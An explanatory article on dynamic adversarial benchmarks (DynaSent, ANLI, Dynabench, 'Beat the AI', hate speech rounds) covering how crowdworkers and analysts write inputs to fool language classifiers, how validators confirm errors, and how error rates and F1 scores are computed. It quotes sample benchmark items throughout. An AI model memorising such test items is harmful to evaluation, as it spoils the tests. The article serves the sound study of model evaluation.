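# Dynamic adversarial benchmarks and annotator disagreement over subjective labels

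## Benchmarks, labels and the case for adding new rounds

A dynamic adversarial benchmark is a test for AI models that people extend in rounds. In each round, writers compose examples that the current model gets wrong, other people check the right answers, and researchers train a new model for the next round. *DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced such a benchmark for sentiment analysis, the task of telling whether a text conveys a good or a bad opinion. One of its 121,634 sentences reads "This concept is really cool in name only." A crowdworker, someone paid online for small tasks, produced it to fool a sentiment model, and the model mistakenly classified it as positive. Of the five people who then labeled the sentence, three chose negative, one chose mixed, and one saw no sentiment.

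The writer wanted the model to make this error. The split among the five readers is more awkward, because scoring a model requires a single right answer for each sentence (the gold label), and here only three of the five readers chose that answer. The other two may not have misread the sentence, since someone could hear "cool in name only" as half a compliment, to the name. Potts and colleagues used the sentence for training but not for testing, because they limited their test data to sentences on which at least four of the five validators (the people who check labels) agreed.

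### What a benchmark is and how it produces a score

A benchmark is a dataset with known answers and a scoring rule, which a research community adopts to compare models on equal terms. In *Dynatask*, Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues (2022) distinguish a dataset from the task it represents. They define a task as a relationship between inputs and outputs, which several datasets can represent. Human behavior determines that relationship. The right output is whatever people would choose when given loose instructions, which works well as long as they choose the same output.

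Researchers divide a benchmark's data into three parts. A model learns from the training set, and its developers use the development set to make choices such as when to stop training or which version to keep. They use the test set only at the end, so that the final score is based on examples that influenced neither the model nor those choices. The first round of DynaSent has 94,459 sentences for training and 3,600 each for development and testing.

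The simplest score is accuracy, the share of examples the model gets right. It can flatter a model when one label is much more common than the others. Take ten sentences, of which six are positive, two negative and two neutral, and a model with a strong lean toward "positive":

| Gold label | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Predicted neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (6) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
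| Negative (2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral (2) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Seven of ten are right, so accuracy is 70%. The F1 score looks at one label at a time and combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct; recall is the share of the examples with that gold label that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

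For "positive", precision is 6/9 and recall is 6/6, which gives an F1 of 0.80. For "negative", precision is 1/1 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 0.67. The model identifies no neutral sentences, so its F1 for "neutral" is 0. Macro-averaged F1 is the plain average of the three, about 0.49. Each label counts equally, however rare it is, so a model that ignores one gets a lower score.

Real models have shown the same lopsidedness. Potts and colleagues tested their first model on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from movie reviews. Its F1 scores, out of 100, were 89.0 for positive sentences, 84.1 for negative ones and only 43.5 for neutral ones, with a macro average of 72.2. They had built the model on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that improved on Google's BERT from 2018. Both are long outdated, and scores from their generation are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

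### Two tasks: sentiment and inference

The sentiment task in DynaSent has three labels. A sentence is positive or negative if it conveys the author's own favorable or unfavorable evaluation, and neutral if it conveys neither. The task includes a neutral label because many sentences express no opinion, and a model with only two options would have to label them positive or negative. For example, four of five validators labeled "I scheduled the work for 3 weeks later" neutral and one labeled it positive, while the model predicted negative.

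The validators also had a fourth option that the model lacked, "mixed", for sentences that express both positive and negative sentiment with neither clearly dominant. Three of five picked it for "Good food nasty attitude by hostesses." Many older datasets have no such category. Their makers took the labels from star ratings and treated three stars as neutral, although a three-star review may just as well come from a customer who loved the food and hated the service. Potts and colleagues attribute their early models' weak scores on the neutral category to this confusion of neutral and mixed reviews.

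In natural language inference (NLI), the model receives a context and a hypothesis and must decide whether the context supports the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Given the context "A woman is playing the guitar on a stage", the hypothesis "Someone is making music" is an entailment, "The stage is empty" is a contradiction, and "The woman is famous" is neutral. "Neutral" therefore means something different in the two tasks. In NLI, it means that the context leaves the question open, regardless of any feeling the text expresses.

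### The complaints against fixed tests

A static benchmark's test set stays the same after its makers collect it. By 2020, two complaints about such benchmarks had become common in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text.

One problem was saturation. Once models reach the top of a benchmark's scale, usually its makers' estimate of human performance, their scores no longer separate better models from worse ones. Benchmarks saturated faster over time. According to Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), models needed about 18 years to match people on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and about six to pass them on the photographs of ImageNet. On GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks from 2018, they needed about one. GLUE's creators had judged that solving it was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods", as Kiela, Bartolo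 and colleagues recall in *Dynabench* (2021). Models soon reached the top of the leaderboard for its harder successor, SuperGLUE, as well.

Kiela and colleagues argued that high scores on a saturated benchmark do not show that models have mastered the task. They cited many studies in which models with excellent benchmark results failed on simple variations. For example, adding one sentence to a passage could make a question-answering model answer incorrectly, and altering a single character could change a text classifier's output.

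Annotation artifacts, the other complaint, are accidental patterns in a dataset that let a model guess the label without doing the task. They help explain how a model can score well and still be fragile. The best-known case comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). A model can do well on it by reading only the hypothesis, even though the label describes how the hypothesis relates to the context. The hypotheses must therefore contain clues to their labels. If people asked to write a contradiction often use "not" or "nobody", for example, a model can learn that those words mean "contradiction" and ignore the context. A cruder artifact appears in datasets of questions about images, where the answer to a question that begins "how many" is frequently "2".

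A held-out test set does not expose the shortcuts a model learns in training. The same people, with the same habits, usually wrote both the training and the test examples, so the shortcuts also work on the test. Potts and colleagues suspect that many of the artifacts in well-known datasets come from small groups of crowdworkers, who tend to settle into similar strategies.

Such shortcuts should be less effective when people are actively trying to fool the model. If a model answers "2" to every question about quantity, a person trying to fool it will notice within minutes and write a dozen questions with other answers. Those questions go into the next training set, the next model loses the habit, and the writers have to look for another weakness. Meta AI compared this to an oral exam, which a student cannot pass by memorizing facts. It also claimed that the process "cannot saturate". That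 is too strong for any single round, because its test set is fixed once published, but it is more plausible for the series as a whole, as long as people can still find mistakes.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, raise the further objection that GLUE and ImageNet should not be treated as measures of general ability. They argue that because any dataset is finite and specific, a high score cannot support a claim about "language understanding" at large. Adding new rounds does not answer this objection, since even a hundred rounds of adversarial sentiment sentences would still test only sentiment.

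### From "Beat the Machine" to Dynabench

Researchers were asking people to hunt for models' mistakes before these complaints about GLUE. In 2015 Joshua Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost published "Beat the Machine", in which they challenged people to find a predictive model's "unknown unknowns", the errors it makes with high confidence. Two years later Allyson Ettinger and colleagues ran Build It Break It, a shared task (an open competition among researchers) that set people who built language systems against people who wrote examples to break them. Emily Dinan and colleagues at Facebook added "fix it" to the name in 2019. They had people attack a system meant to keep dialogue safe, then trained it on the successful attacks, in a repeating cycle.

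Adversarial NLI (ANLI), published in 2020, applied the cycle to a standard research task on a large scale. Yixin Nie and colleagues showed each writer a context and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that the model would misclassify. Writers worked against a single BERT model in the first of three rounds, and against a group of RoBERTa models in the second and third. The RoBERTa models' training data included the ANLI examples collected up to that point. Models of the time that scored above 90% on SNLI and a similar dataset, MultiNLI, could not get past 50% on the later rounds, on a task with three possible answers. GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, did barely better than chance when given only a few examples. Nie and colleagues described the goal as a "moving post", a target that shifts as models improve.

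Facebook (now Meta) opened Dynabench on September 24, 2020, to let researchers run this kind of collection in a web browser. A writer enters an example, sees the model's response almost at once and can try again. Kiela and colleagues hypothesize that the field can make faster progress by evaluating models and collecting data dynamically, with people and models in the loop, than by using the traditional static approach. They favor adversarial examples because they think performance on the worst input matters more than performance on the average one, at least for systems that people will depend on. Meta AI called the platform "a scientific experiment", which was a fair description because nobody had yet shown that the hypothesis was true.

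Dynabench began with four English tasks. The natural language inference task added a fourth round to ANLI. In the question answering task, the model had to pick out the words in a Wikipedia passage that answered a question. The sentiment task became the second round of DynaSent. For hate speech detection, the organizers hired and trained analysts instead of relying on crowdworkers, because the judgments were difficult. Dynabench had collected about 268,000 examples across the four tasks by the time of its 2021 paper.

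### Who runs the platform now

At first, adding a task to Dynabench took months of programming. Thrush and colleagues reduced this to writing a short configuration file, and in 2022 they counted 24 tasks, 5,595 crowdworkers and 559,229 examples on the platform. Some of the newer users had no interest in fooling models and used only the leaderboard and the evaluation service. They included the organizers of a large machine translation competition and of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on small amounts of text. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the BabyLM organizers chose Dynabench because they wanted a leaderboard that would stay open after the contest ended.

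Meta no longer runs Dynabench. Facebook Research's original code repository for the platform directs visitors to MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for MLPerf, its speed tests for AI hardware. MLCommons first set up a working group for Dynabench alone. (Its announcement gives 2018 as the platform's launch year, but Facebook's launch post is dated 2020.) It later merged that group with DataPerf, a project on measuring dataset quality, to form the Data-centric Machine Learning Research group. Max Bartolo, an original Dynabench contributor, is one of the merged group's chairs.

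It is unclear whether anyone still collects adversarial examples there. MLCommons' undated web page, *Data-centric ML*, lists plans to support the existing tasks and add three new ones a year, including a major one such as safety. It also lists finding "a sustainable funding model" as a goal and reports no recent rounds. Either way, anyone who wanted to continue DynaSent would need a new source of validators, because Potts and colleagues recruited theirs through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks that Amazon has scheduled to close permanently on September 30, 2026.

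## How a round of adversarial data collection works

ANLI shows the cycle at its simplest, and Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, describe each step of it.

### One attack, from passage to confirmed error

The writers worked on Mechanical Turk. Each writer received a context and a target label, and had to write a hypothesis that fitted both but that the model would label incorrectly. The instructions described the three labels in everyday terms, as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither. After each attempt, the writer saw the probability the model gave to each label. If the model got the label right, the writer could try again, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds. If a change of wording had cut the model's confidence in the right label from 95% to 60%, for example, the writer could see it was worth pushing further.

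One context in the third round came from a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby field during play. It tussled with a player, the crowd chanted its name, and the players escorted it off. The target label was entailment, and the writer submitted "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field." People don't usually chant a name unless they think they know it, so the hypothesis follows from the story. The model chose neutral. Writers who fooled the model also had to explain why they thought it had failed, and this writer suspected that the word "believe" had made the statement look uncertain. Two validators then read the pair and both chose entailment, which confirmed the model's error.

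Two validators checked every apparent error. If both agreed with the writer, the error counted. If only one did, a third validator decided. In one such case, according to the context, melee weapons are for hand-to-hand fighting, as opposed to weapons that act at a distance. The writer offered "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" as a contradiction, and the model labeled it entailment. One validator agreed with the writer, another chose neutral, and the third sided with the writer, so the model's answer counted as wrong. Two validators who agreed on a different label could also overrule the writer. The researchers used those examples only for training and discarded any on which no two validators agreed.

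A confirmed error is therefore an answer that two people rejected, and it may not be a mistake in logic. For example, in a short story about a survey, a man called Greg gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The writer and both validators called this a contradiction, because in ordinary talk "some" suggests "not all". The model predicted entailment, which is correct in formal logic, since anyone who gives all of the information has also given some of it. Such cases seem to have been uncommon, since an expert in linguistics who reviewed 500 development examples from each round flagged only 3 to 4% as ambiguous or debatable.

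### Why only confirmed errors earn a bonus

A writer can make any model appear wrong by giving an example a false label. Given the goose story, someone could write "A goose ran onto the field" and label it a contradiction, so that the model would be marked wrong for giving the correct label. To discourage this, Nie and colleagues paid writers a standard rate, plus a bonus only when the model's label differed from the writer's and the validators agreed with the writer.

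In round 1, the model disagreed with the writer's label on 29.68% of the hypotheses, but validators confirmed errors on only 18.33%. In round 2, the figures were 16.59% and 8.07%, so validators confirmed only about half of the apparent errors. That is roughly what one would expect against a stronger model. Genuine errors become rarer while writers keep making mistakes at much the same rate, so writers' mistakes account for a larger share of the apparent errors. Later work calls the confirmed figure the validated model error rate, which is the number of model errors that validators confirm divided by the number of examples collected.

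This checking adds to the cost of each example. According to figures Kiela and colleagues collected from the creators of several datasets, an ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and validate, compared with roughly $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI.

A flat bonus has another weakness, in that it rewards a barely acceptable example as much as an excellent one. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, rewarded the writers of a question answering dataset with a graded score instead:

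score = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Here μ is the probability that a skilled person answers the question correctly minus the same probability for a skilled model. The term δ measures how much the most skilled people differ in their chances of answering correctly, which is a sign of an ambiguous question, and κ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the question separates strong players from weak ones. Sung and colleagues estimate all three from the answers that people and models gave. With μ at 0.4 and κ at 0.5, a question scores 0.6 if δ is 0 and 0.48 if δ is 0.25. "What is a capital of Georgia?" should score low, because the answer could be Atlanta or Tbilisi, and skill doesn't help anyone guess which one the writer meant. Because δ is a mean deviation of probabilities, it cannot exceed 0.5, so the explicit discount for ambiguity lowers a score by at most a third, and most of the penalty has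 to come through μ and κ.

Question writers have to be experts to challenge more recent models. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected difficult academic questions for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, and rejected any that leading models could already answer. They logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions stumped the models and went to reviewers with graduate degrees, and 2,500 made the final set. The prizes totaled $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Writers of accepted questions could also become co-authors of the paper, which may have mattered more to professors than the money.

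### What goes into the test set

ANLI's development and test sets contain only confirmed model errors. The training set also includes hypotheses that the model classified correctly, which nobody checked. Round 1 produced 16,946 training examples and 1,000 each for development and testing. Based on the published error rate, only about 1,500 of the training examples can have been confirmed errors, and most of the rest are hypotheses that the model classified correctly.

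The first target model, built on BERT, scores 0.0% on the round 1 test set because the set by design contains only examples that model got wrong. The score doesn't measure how good the model was, since even a model that erred once in a million attempts would score zero on its own errors.

Some questions that a model answers wrongly during collection are hard only for that particular copy of the model. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected questions that a reading comprehension model had answered wrongly, then retrained the same model on the same data with a different random seed, which changes its starting values and the order of the training examples. The original models had scored zero on the development questions by design. The retrained copies gave exactly the right answer to between 10.7% and 19.7% of them, depending on the model.

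From round 2 onward, Nie and colleagues dealt with this by training several RoBERTa models with different seeds and drawing one at random for each attempt, so a writer could no longer keep exploiting the quirks of a single model. The RoBERTa target models scored 19.3% on the round 2 test set and 20.4% on the round 3 set, below the 33% expected from random guessing. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the writers had found weaknesses common to RoBERTa models. A BERT model that had also trained on the round 1 data scored 32.6% on the round 2 test set, about the same as guessing, which supports their interpretation and suggests that the difficulty was partly specific to RoBERTa. For the fourth round, on Dynabench, the organizers used two models with different architectures as joint targets.

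Scores on Humanity's Last Exam show a similar pattern. Models that predate its release scored a few percent, such as 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1. Phan and colleagues attribute scores above zero to chance, since a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt, and they warn against treating small changes in scores near zero as progress.

Models can also take a shortcut by learning to recognize the habits of the people who wrote their training data, so Nie and colleagues reserved some writers' work for ANLI's test set. They found "negligible differences" between this part of the test set and the whole. However, a RoBERTa model trained on all the data scored 53.7% on the full test set and 49.7% on the examples by test-only writers. Before any training on ANLI, a RoBERTa model had scored 31.1% and 31.4%. Because the four-point gap appears only after training on ANLI, it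 seems to reflect a small amount of learned writing style.

### Three rounds of ANLI

| Round | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Tries, mean (median) | Mean time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 (2) | 199 seconds |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 (4) | 355 seconds |
| 3 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 (4) | 284 seconds |
| 3, Wikipedia only | 14.79% | 6.92% | 7.4 (5) | 337 seconds |

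The biggest change comes between rounds 1 and 2, when RoBERTa replaced BERT and the training data grew to include round 1 and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The validated model error rate fell by more than half. The mean number of tries nearly doubled to 6.4, but some of that increase comes from removing the round 1 rule that writers had to stop after five tries. The median, which doubled from two to four, is a safer measure because a limit of five in round 2 would not have changed it.

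The error rate rose slightly in round 3, even though the new RoBERTa models had also trained on the round 2 data. Nie and colleagues had changed the passages, which came only from Wikipedia in rounds 1 and 2. For round 3 they added news, fiction, courtroom and debate transcripts, how-to articles and some longer texts from an older inference dataset. On the Wikipedia passages alone, the error rate kept falling, to 6.92%, which implies that it was about 9% on the rest.

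The passages also shaped the attacks. Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, which writers used in their hypotheses. In one successful attack, the context described the 2004 horror film *Toolbox Murders* as a remake of a 1978 film with the same title. The writer's hypothesis was that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old, which was true in 2019, but the model labeled it a contradiction. Reasoning about numbers featured in 38% of the development examples analyzed from round 1 and 32% of those from round 2, but in only 10% from round 3, where far fewer contexts contained numbers.

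Nie and colleagues state that these rates measure the model only if the quality of the writers and the difficulty of the passages stay constant. In ANLI, the difficulty of the passages clearly changed. Pay also rose as the rounds got harder, which may have led writers to try harder. The fall from 18.33% to 8.07% is large enough that the stronger model very likely explains most of it. The later changes, of about a point in either direction, are much harder to interpret.

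### Changing only the target: "Beat the AI"

Bartolo and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, keeping the instructions and pay the same and changing only the target model. Each writer saw a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question about it and highlighted the answer. The three target models, from weakest to strongest, were BiDAF (which predates large pretrained language models), BERT and RoBERTa. All three were trained on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

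An answer in this task is a stretch of text, so a model can be partly right. Bartolo and colleagues used word-level F1 to compare the model's answer with the question writer's, and the model won if F1 was above 40%. If the writer highlighted "New York" and the model answered "New York City", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, so the model wins. Automatic rules like this make mistakes. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022) describes three annotators with postgraduate training in linguistics and language processing who attacked a reading model on Dynabench. In their judgment, the platform sometimes reported that they had fooled the model when they had not, and sometimes missed a real error.

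Writers beat BiDAF with 59.4% of their questions, BERT with 47.1% and RoBERTa with 44.0%. The rates fell in the expected order, but only slightly from BERT to RoBERTa. They were measured before validation, so they aren't comparable with ANLI's 8.60%. Bartolo and colleagues kept only the questions that beat the model, 12,000 for each target model, whereas ANLI also used failed attacks as training data.

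In samples of 100 questions from each dataset, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the SQuAD questions, compared with 8% of the questions that beat BiDAF. Their writers relied more on paraphrase, outside knowledge and combining facts from different places in the passage.

Stronger targets also led to questions that were harder for people. Bartolo and colleagues counted a question as answerable if at least one of three other people gave the writer's answer. Of the questions written against BiDAF, 87.95% passed, compared with 82.63% of those written against RoBERTa. Even after the researchers removed the unanswerable questions, people's F1 on the test sets was 78.5 for the BiDAF questions and 73.7 for the RoBERTa ones. A writer who has trouble fooling a good model may end up with an obscure or badly posed question, so some of the 44.0% success rate against RoBERTa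 probably reflects poor questions. That would make the real difference between the models larger than the difference in success rates.

### Trained analysts and label-flipping edits

For the hate speech task, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, recruited 20 analysts, trained them at length and paid them £16 an hour. Over four rounds the team produced 41,255 entries, just over half of them hateful. The first target model was RoBERTa trained on 11 existing datasets with 468,928 entries in total.

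In round 1, the analysts tried to trick the model. From round 2 onward, half of the data consisted of minimal edits, in which an analyst changed an existing entry just enough to flip its label, for example by negating an attack or replacing the group under attack with "the local council". A model that flags any text that mentions a particular group or has an aggressive tone will get either the original or the edited entry wrong. The analysts made these edits without seeing the model's response.

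The target models' error rates in the four rounds were 54.7%, 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7%. The first model was especially prone to false alarms, misclassifying 64.6% of the harmless entries and 49.2% of the hateful ones. Some of the steep drop in round 2 may come from a change in the entries. Round 1 consisted entirely of live attacks, while half of the round 2 entries were edits that nobody had tuned against the model.

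A larger share of the hateful entries also came to be what Vidgen and colleagues call "animosity", meaning implicit or subtle abuse. It rose from 15% in round 2 to 29% in round 4. In the rounds with such labels, the models missed 46.4% of animosity and 18.2% of open threats. Because of these changes, and because the analysts got better at their job, the model may have improved between rounds 3 and 4 even though its error rate barely changed. Vidgen and colleagues say that the error rate may understate how much the models improved.

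Although analysts were paid by the hour, some still tried to raise the model's error rate. In round 2, some wrote from templates, changing only the name of the group in a fixed insult, partly to cover many groups and partly to exploit a weakness they had found. A model easily learns such repetitive entries in training, so Vidgen and colleagues banned templates. They also found that a model performed substantially worse on entries from analysts whose work was not in its training data, so about half of each test set comes from analysts who wrote none of the training or development data. Unlike ANLI's test sets, these include entries that the target model classified correctly, so it does not automatically score zero on them.

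### Comparing error rates

Dynabench's first four tasks had these validated model error rates when Kiela and colleagues described the platform:

| Task | Examples | Validated model error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech | 41,255 | 43.90% |

Kiela and colleagues warn that the rates for the four tasks are not necessarily comparable, because the interfaces and target models differed. The rates alone therefore don't show that hate speech was the hardest task for the models of the time. The writers and their assignments also differed. The hate speech writers were trained analysts, while many of DynaSent's writers were crowdworkers who edited existing review sentences. A question answering model can go wrong by highlighting any of hundreds of stretches of text, while a hate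 speech model chooses between only two labels.

The error rates also seem to be calculated from different counts. ANLI's three rounds account for all but about 1,000 of the 170,294 inference examples and had an overall error rate of 9.52%, so the 33.24% figure cannot describe the whole set. It probably covers only the new fourth round, since 342 errors in 1,029 examples would give that rate. For hate speech, Vidgen and colleagues report an overall error rate of 36.6%, while Kiela and colleagues report 43.90% for the same number of entries.

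*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) describes an experiment that produced properly comparable rates. The researchers assigned each crowdworker at random to one of four question answering models and did not reveal which. Everyone earned $0.20 per question and $0.50 more for each confirmed error, whichever model they faced, and nobody could write more than 50 questions. The researchers then computed each writer's own error rate and averaged over the writers:

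mvMER = (1 / number of writers) × Σ (confirmed errors by writer *i* / examples by writer *i*)

The abbreviation stands for macro-averaged validated model error rate. Suppose one writer beats the model with 5 questions out of 50 and another with 3 out of 5. Pooling their questions gives 8/55, or 14.5%, which mostly reflects the prolific writer. Averaging the writers' rates, 10% and 60%, gives 35%. The average keeps a few prolific writers from dominating the result, but it gives a lot of weight to someone who wrote only five questions.

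All four models were versions of RoBERTa with different training data. The results show how far a live attack can diverge from a fixed adversarial test:

| Training data | F1 on the "Beat the AI" questions written against RoBERTa | mvMER in live attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and "Beat the AI" | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| The same plus 314,811 machine-written questions | 58.0 | 8.8% |
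| The same plus about 1.8 million machine-written questions | 57.8 | 12.3% |

Adding the "Beat the AI" questions to the training data doubled the model's score on the fixed test but made it only slightly harder to fool. The smaller batch of machine-written questions added five points to that score, and people could then fool the model only half as often.

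## Where the test sentences come from

ANLI's writers were given a passage and wrote every hypothesis from scratch. For DynaSent, Potts and colleagues tried three methods: writing sentences from scratch, taking existing sentences from online reviews, and asking crowdworkers to edit a sentence from a real review. The source affects how natural the sentences are and how many artifacts they contain.

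### Searching eight million reviews

The sentences in DynaSent's first round came from existing Yelp reviews, not from people trying to fool a model in real time. Potts and colleagues trained their first RoBERTa-based classifier, Model 0, on five public sentiment datasets, mostly reviews from Amazon (3 million) and Yelp (650,000). They then used Model 0 to search the Yelp Academic Dataset, which contains 8,021,122 reviews of restaurants and other businesses, for sentences it was likely to get wrong.

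The review sentences had no individual labels, so the researchers used the star ratings to guess where the errors were. In half of their sample, Model 0 had classified a sentence from a one-star review as positive or a sentence from a five-star review as negative.

A mismatch like this only suggests that the model made an error, because the rating applies to the whole review and the model classifies a single sentence. A customer might write "The bread was lovely", complain about a two-hour wait for the main course and give the restaurant one star. Model 0 would be correct to label the sentence about the bread positive, but the rule would still select it. Other sentences in an angry review just report facts, such as when the customer arrived.

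Five validators labeled each sentence. For 47% of the sentences, their majority label was positive, negative or neutral and Model 0 had predicted something else. One confirmed error was "I was very mistaken, it was much more!", which the model labeled negative and four of the five validators labeled positive. Neutral, meaning that the sentence expressed no opinion, was the majority label for 45,076 of the 94,459 training sentences, more than positive and negative combined.

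Reviewers wrote these sentences to tell other customers about a business, not to fool a classifier. They are also a larger and more varied group than the crowdworkers a project can recruit, though still an unusual one. The *dynasent datasheet*, which documents the data, describes what round 1 represents as "a very narrow slice" of English. A search also cannot find a kind of sentence that no reviewer wrote.

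### A live attack on Model 1

For the second round, the researchers trained a new model, Model 1, again starting from RoBERTa. They gave the round 1 sentences about as much weight as all the older data combined, and cut the Yelp reviews to 90,000 and the Amazon reviews to 400,000. Crowdworkers then used Dynabench to write sentences meant to make Model 1 misclassify them.

Each writer aimed for a particular label and, in most of the round, began with a real Yelp sentence they could edit freely. The instructions gave the example "The team did a great job." Someone who wanted a negative sentence could change it to "The host did a great job of making me feel unwanted" and check whether the model still labeled it positive. Writers had up to ten attempts per task and earned $0.30, plus another $0.30 if validators confirmed the model's error.

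Writers fooled Model 1 about 19% of the time, far below the 47% in round 1. Potts and colleagues offer three explanations. Model 1 was hard to fool, so many writers used up their attempts, and the researchers kept the failed sentences. Some writers apparently misunderstood the goal and entered sentences that the model handled correctly. Writers often produced sentences with mixed sentiment, for which the model had no label.

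The target model changed along with the source of the sentences, so the drop doesn't show that harvesting sentences works better than writing them. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same model.

Kiela and colleagues list a validated model error rate of 35.00% for sentiment, much higher than the 19%. Their count of 19,975 examples is the same as the size of DynaSent's second round, although they list three rounds for the task and DynaSent has two. Neither paper reconciles the two error rates.

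### Why the target model scores exactly 33.3

ANLI's test sets contain only errors, so the first target model scores zero on its own round. Potts and colleagues designed their test sets so that the target model would perform at chance, with an F1 of 33.3 for each of the three labels. An even grid like this one produces those scores for round 1:

| Gold label | Model 0 says positive | Model 0 says negative | Model 0 says neutral |
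|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (1,200) | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Negative (1,200) | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Neutral (1,200) | 400 | 400 | 400 |

For every label, precision and recall are both 400/1,200, so F1 is one third. The round 2 test set has 240 sentences per label, or 80 per cell.

On a set like this, the target model labels a third of the sentences correctly, and its answers don't help predict the gold labels. On a set that contains only its errors, anyone who knows the model's answer can rule out one of the three labels and reach 50% by guessing between the other two. A model closely related to the target will therefore tend to score below chance on an errors-only set, as the RoBERTa models did on ANLI, but near chance on DynaSent.

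The researchers also balanced the round 1 test set so that the star rating of the original review did not predict a sentence's label. They had used the ratings to choose sentences, which could easily have introduced an imbalance.

Like the zero on ANLI, the 33.3 is a product of the design, which affects how to read the macro-averaged F1 scores of the two models:

| Test set | Model 0 | Model 1 |
|---|---|---|
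| DynaSent round 1 | 33.3 | 81.4 |
| DynaSent round 2 | 56.8 | 33.3 |
| Yelp | 79.7 | 73.1 |
| Amazon | 76.6 | 72.5 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 72.2 | 72.7 |

Model 1 gained 48 points on round 1. Any model other than Model 0 would probably have gained some of those points, because the researchers had built the test set around Model 0's mistakes. The same effect explains why Model 0 beats Model 1 on round 2, where the writers were trying to fool Model 1.

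Model 1 lost 6.6 points on Yelp reviews and 4.1 on Amazon reviews. Potts and colleagues regret the losses but consider them expected, because DynaSent's labels, especially neutral, follow a different standard from star ratings. They had also removed more than four-fifths of the Yelp and Amazon training data, and the scores do not show how much each change contributed to the losses.

Both models are now outdated. In *ELECTRA and GPT-4o* (2025), a fine-tuned GPT-4o combined with a fine-tuned ELECTRA, a smaller model from 2020, scored 87.9 on round 1 and 80.0 on round 2. Potts and colleagues conservatively estimate that people score 88.0 and 90.0. By their standard, models had about solved round 1 by early 2025, but not round 2. The team had planned to start another round once models solved both. GPT-4o is now outdated too, so the gap on round 2 may have closed since.

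### Editing a sentence or starting from nothing

Potts and colleagues ran small pilots of two conditions before settling on edited sentences for round 2. Writers tried to fool the model, either with a Yelp sentence as a prompt or with no further guidance.

The researchers first checked whether writers used the prompts. They counted the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn each prompt into the finished sentence, a measure called edit distance, and divided the count by the length of the longer text. Turning "good food" into "no good food" takes three insertions and gives a twelve-character text, so the distance is 3/12, or 0.25. The distances formed two clusters, one of light edits and one of heavy rewrites. Almost nobody submitted the prompt unchanged or ignored it completely.

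Edited sentences were generally longer than those written from scratch, and closer in length to the harvested sentences of round 1. They also had a larger vocabulary. Because longer sentences contain more distinct words, the researchers corrected for length by taking five words from each of 100 sentences and counting the distinct words among them. They repeated this 500 times for each condition, and the edited sentences still had considerably more distinct words.

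Many of the writers who worked without a prompt attributed an opinion to other people and then denied it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong." Dozens of the unprompted sentences follow this pattern, and individual writers also repeatedly used tricks of their own.

If such a pattern appeared in both the training and the test data, it would become an artifact. Potts and colleagues therefore put all the unprompted sentences in the training set and flagged them so that other researchers can treat them separately. They also made sure that each development and test sentence had its own prompt, because two edits of one prompt can be nearly identical.

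These comparisons cover only style, so they don't show whether prompts helped writers fool the model more often. The language is also not always natural. The round 2 training data, which mix the two conditions, include "once upon a time the model made a super decision." Kiela and colleagues concede that crowdworkers' sentences are likely to be unnatural, and would ideally combine adversarial data with naturally occurring text. DynaSent does this by pairing a round of harvested sentences with a round of written ones.

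### Suggestions from a generative model

DynaSent's prompts were ready-made sentences, but a generative model can produce suggestions on demand. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (*Models in the Loop*, 2021) tested whether such suggestions help writers in the question answering task. The writer highlighted an answer in a Wikipedia passage, and the language model BART proposed a question to go with it. The writer could accept the question, change it, ask for another or write their own. The researchers divided crowdworkers at random among twenty versions of the task and collected 2,000 validated questions in each.

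The target model was very hard to beat. It was a version of ELECTRA that had trained on the "Beat the AI" questions as well as machine-written ones, and it led the Dynabench leaderboard at the time. The table compares unaided writers with those who had help from a generator trained on the "Beat the AI" questions:

| Help for the writer | Median time per question | Validated model error rate | Time per confirmed error |
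|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 seconds | 1.86% | 81 minutes |
| The generator's most probable questions | 54.2 seconds | 3.09% | 41 minutes |
| Questions the target model answered worst | 63.9 seconds | 6.30% | 21 minutes |
| Most probable questions, plus a suggested answer | 38.5 seconds | 5.63% | 16 minutes |
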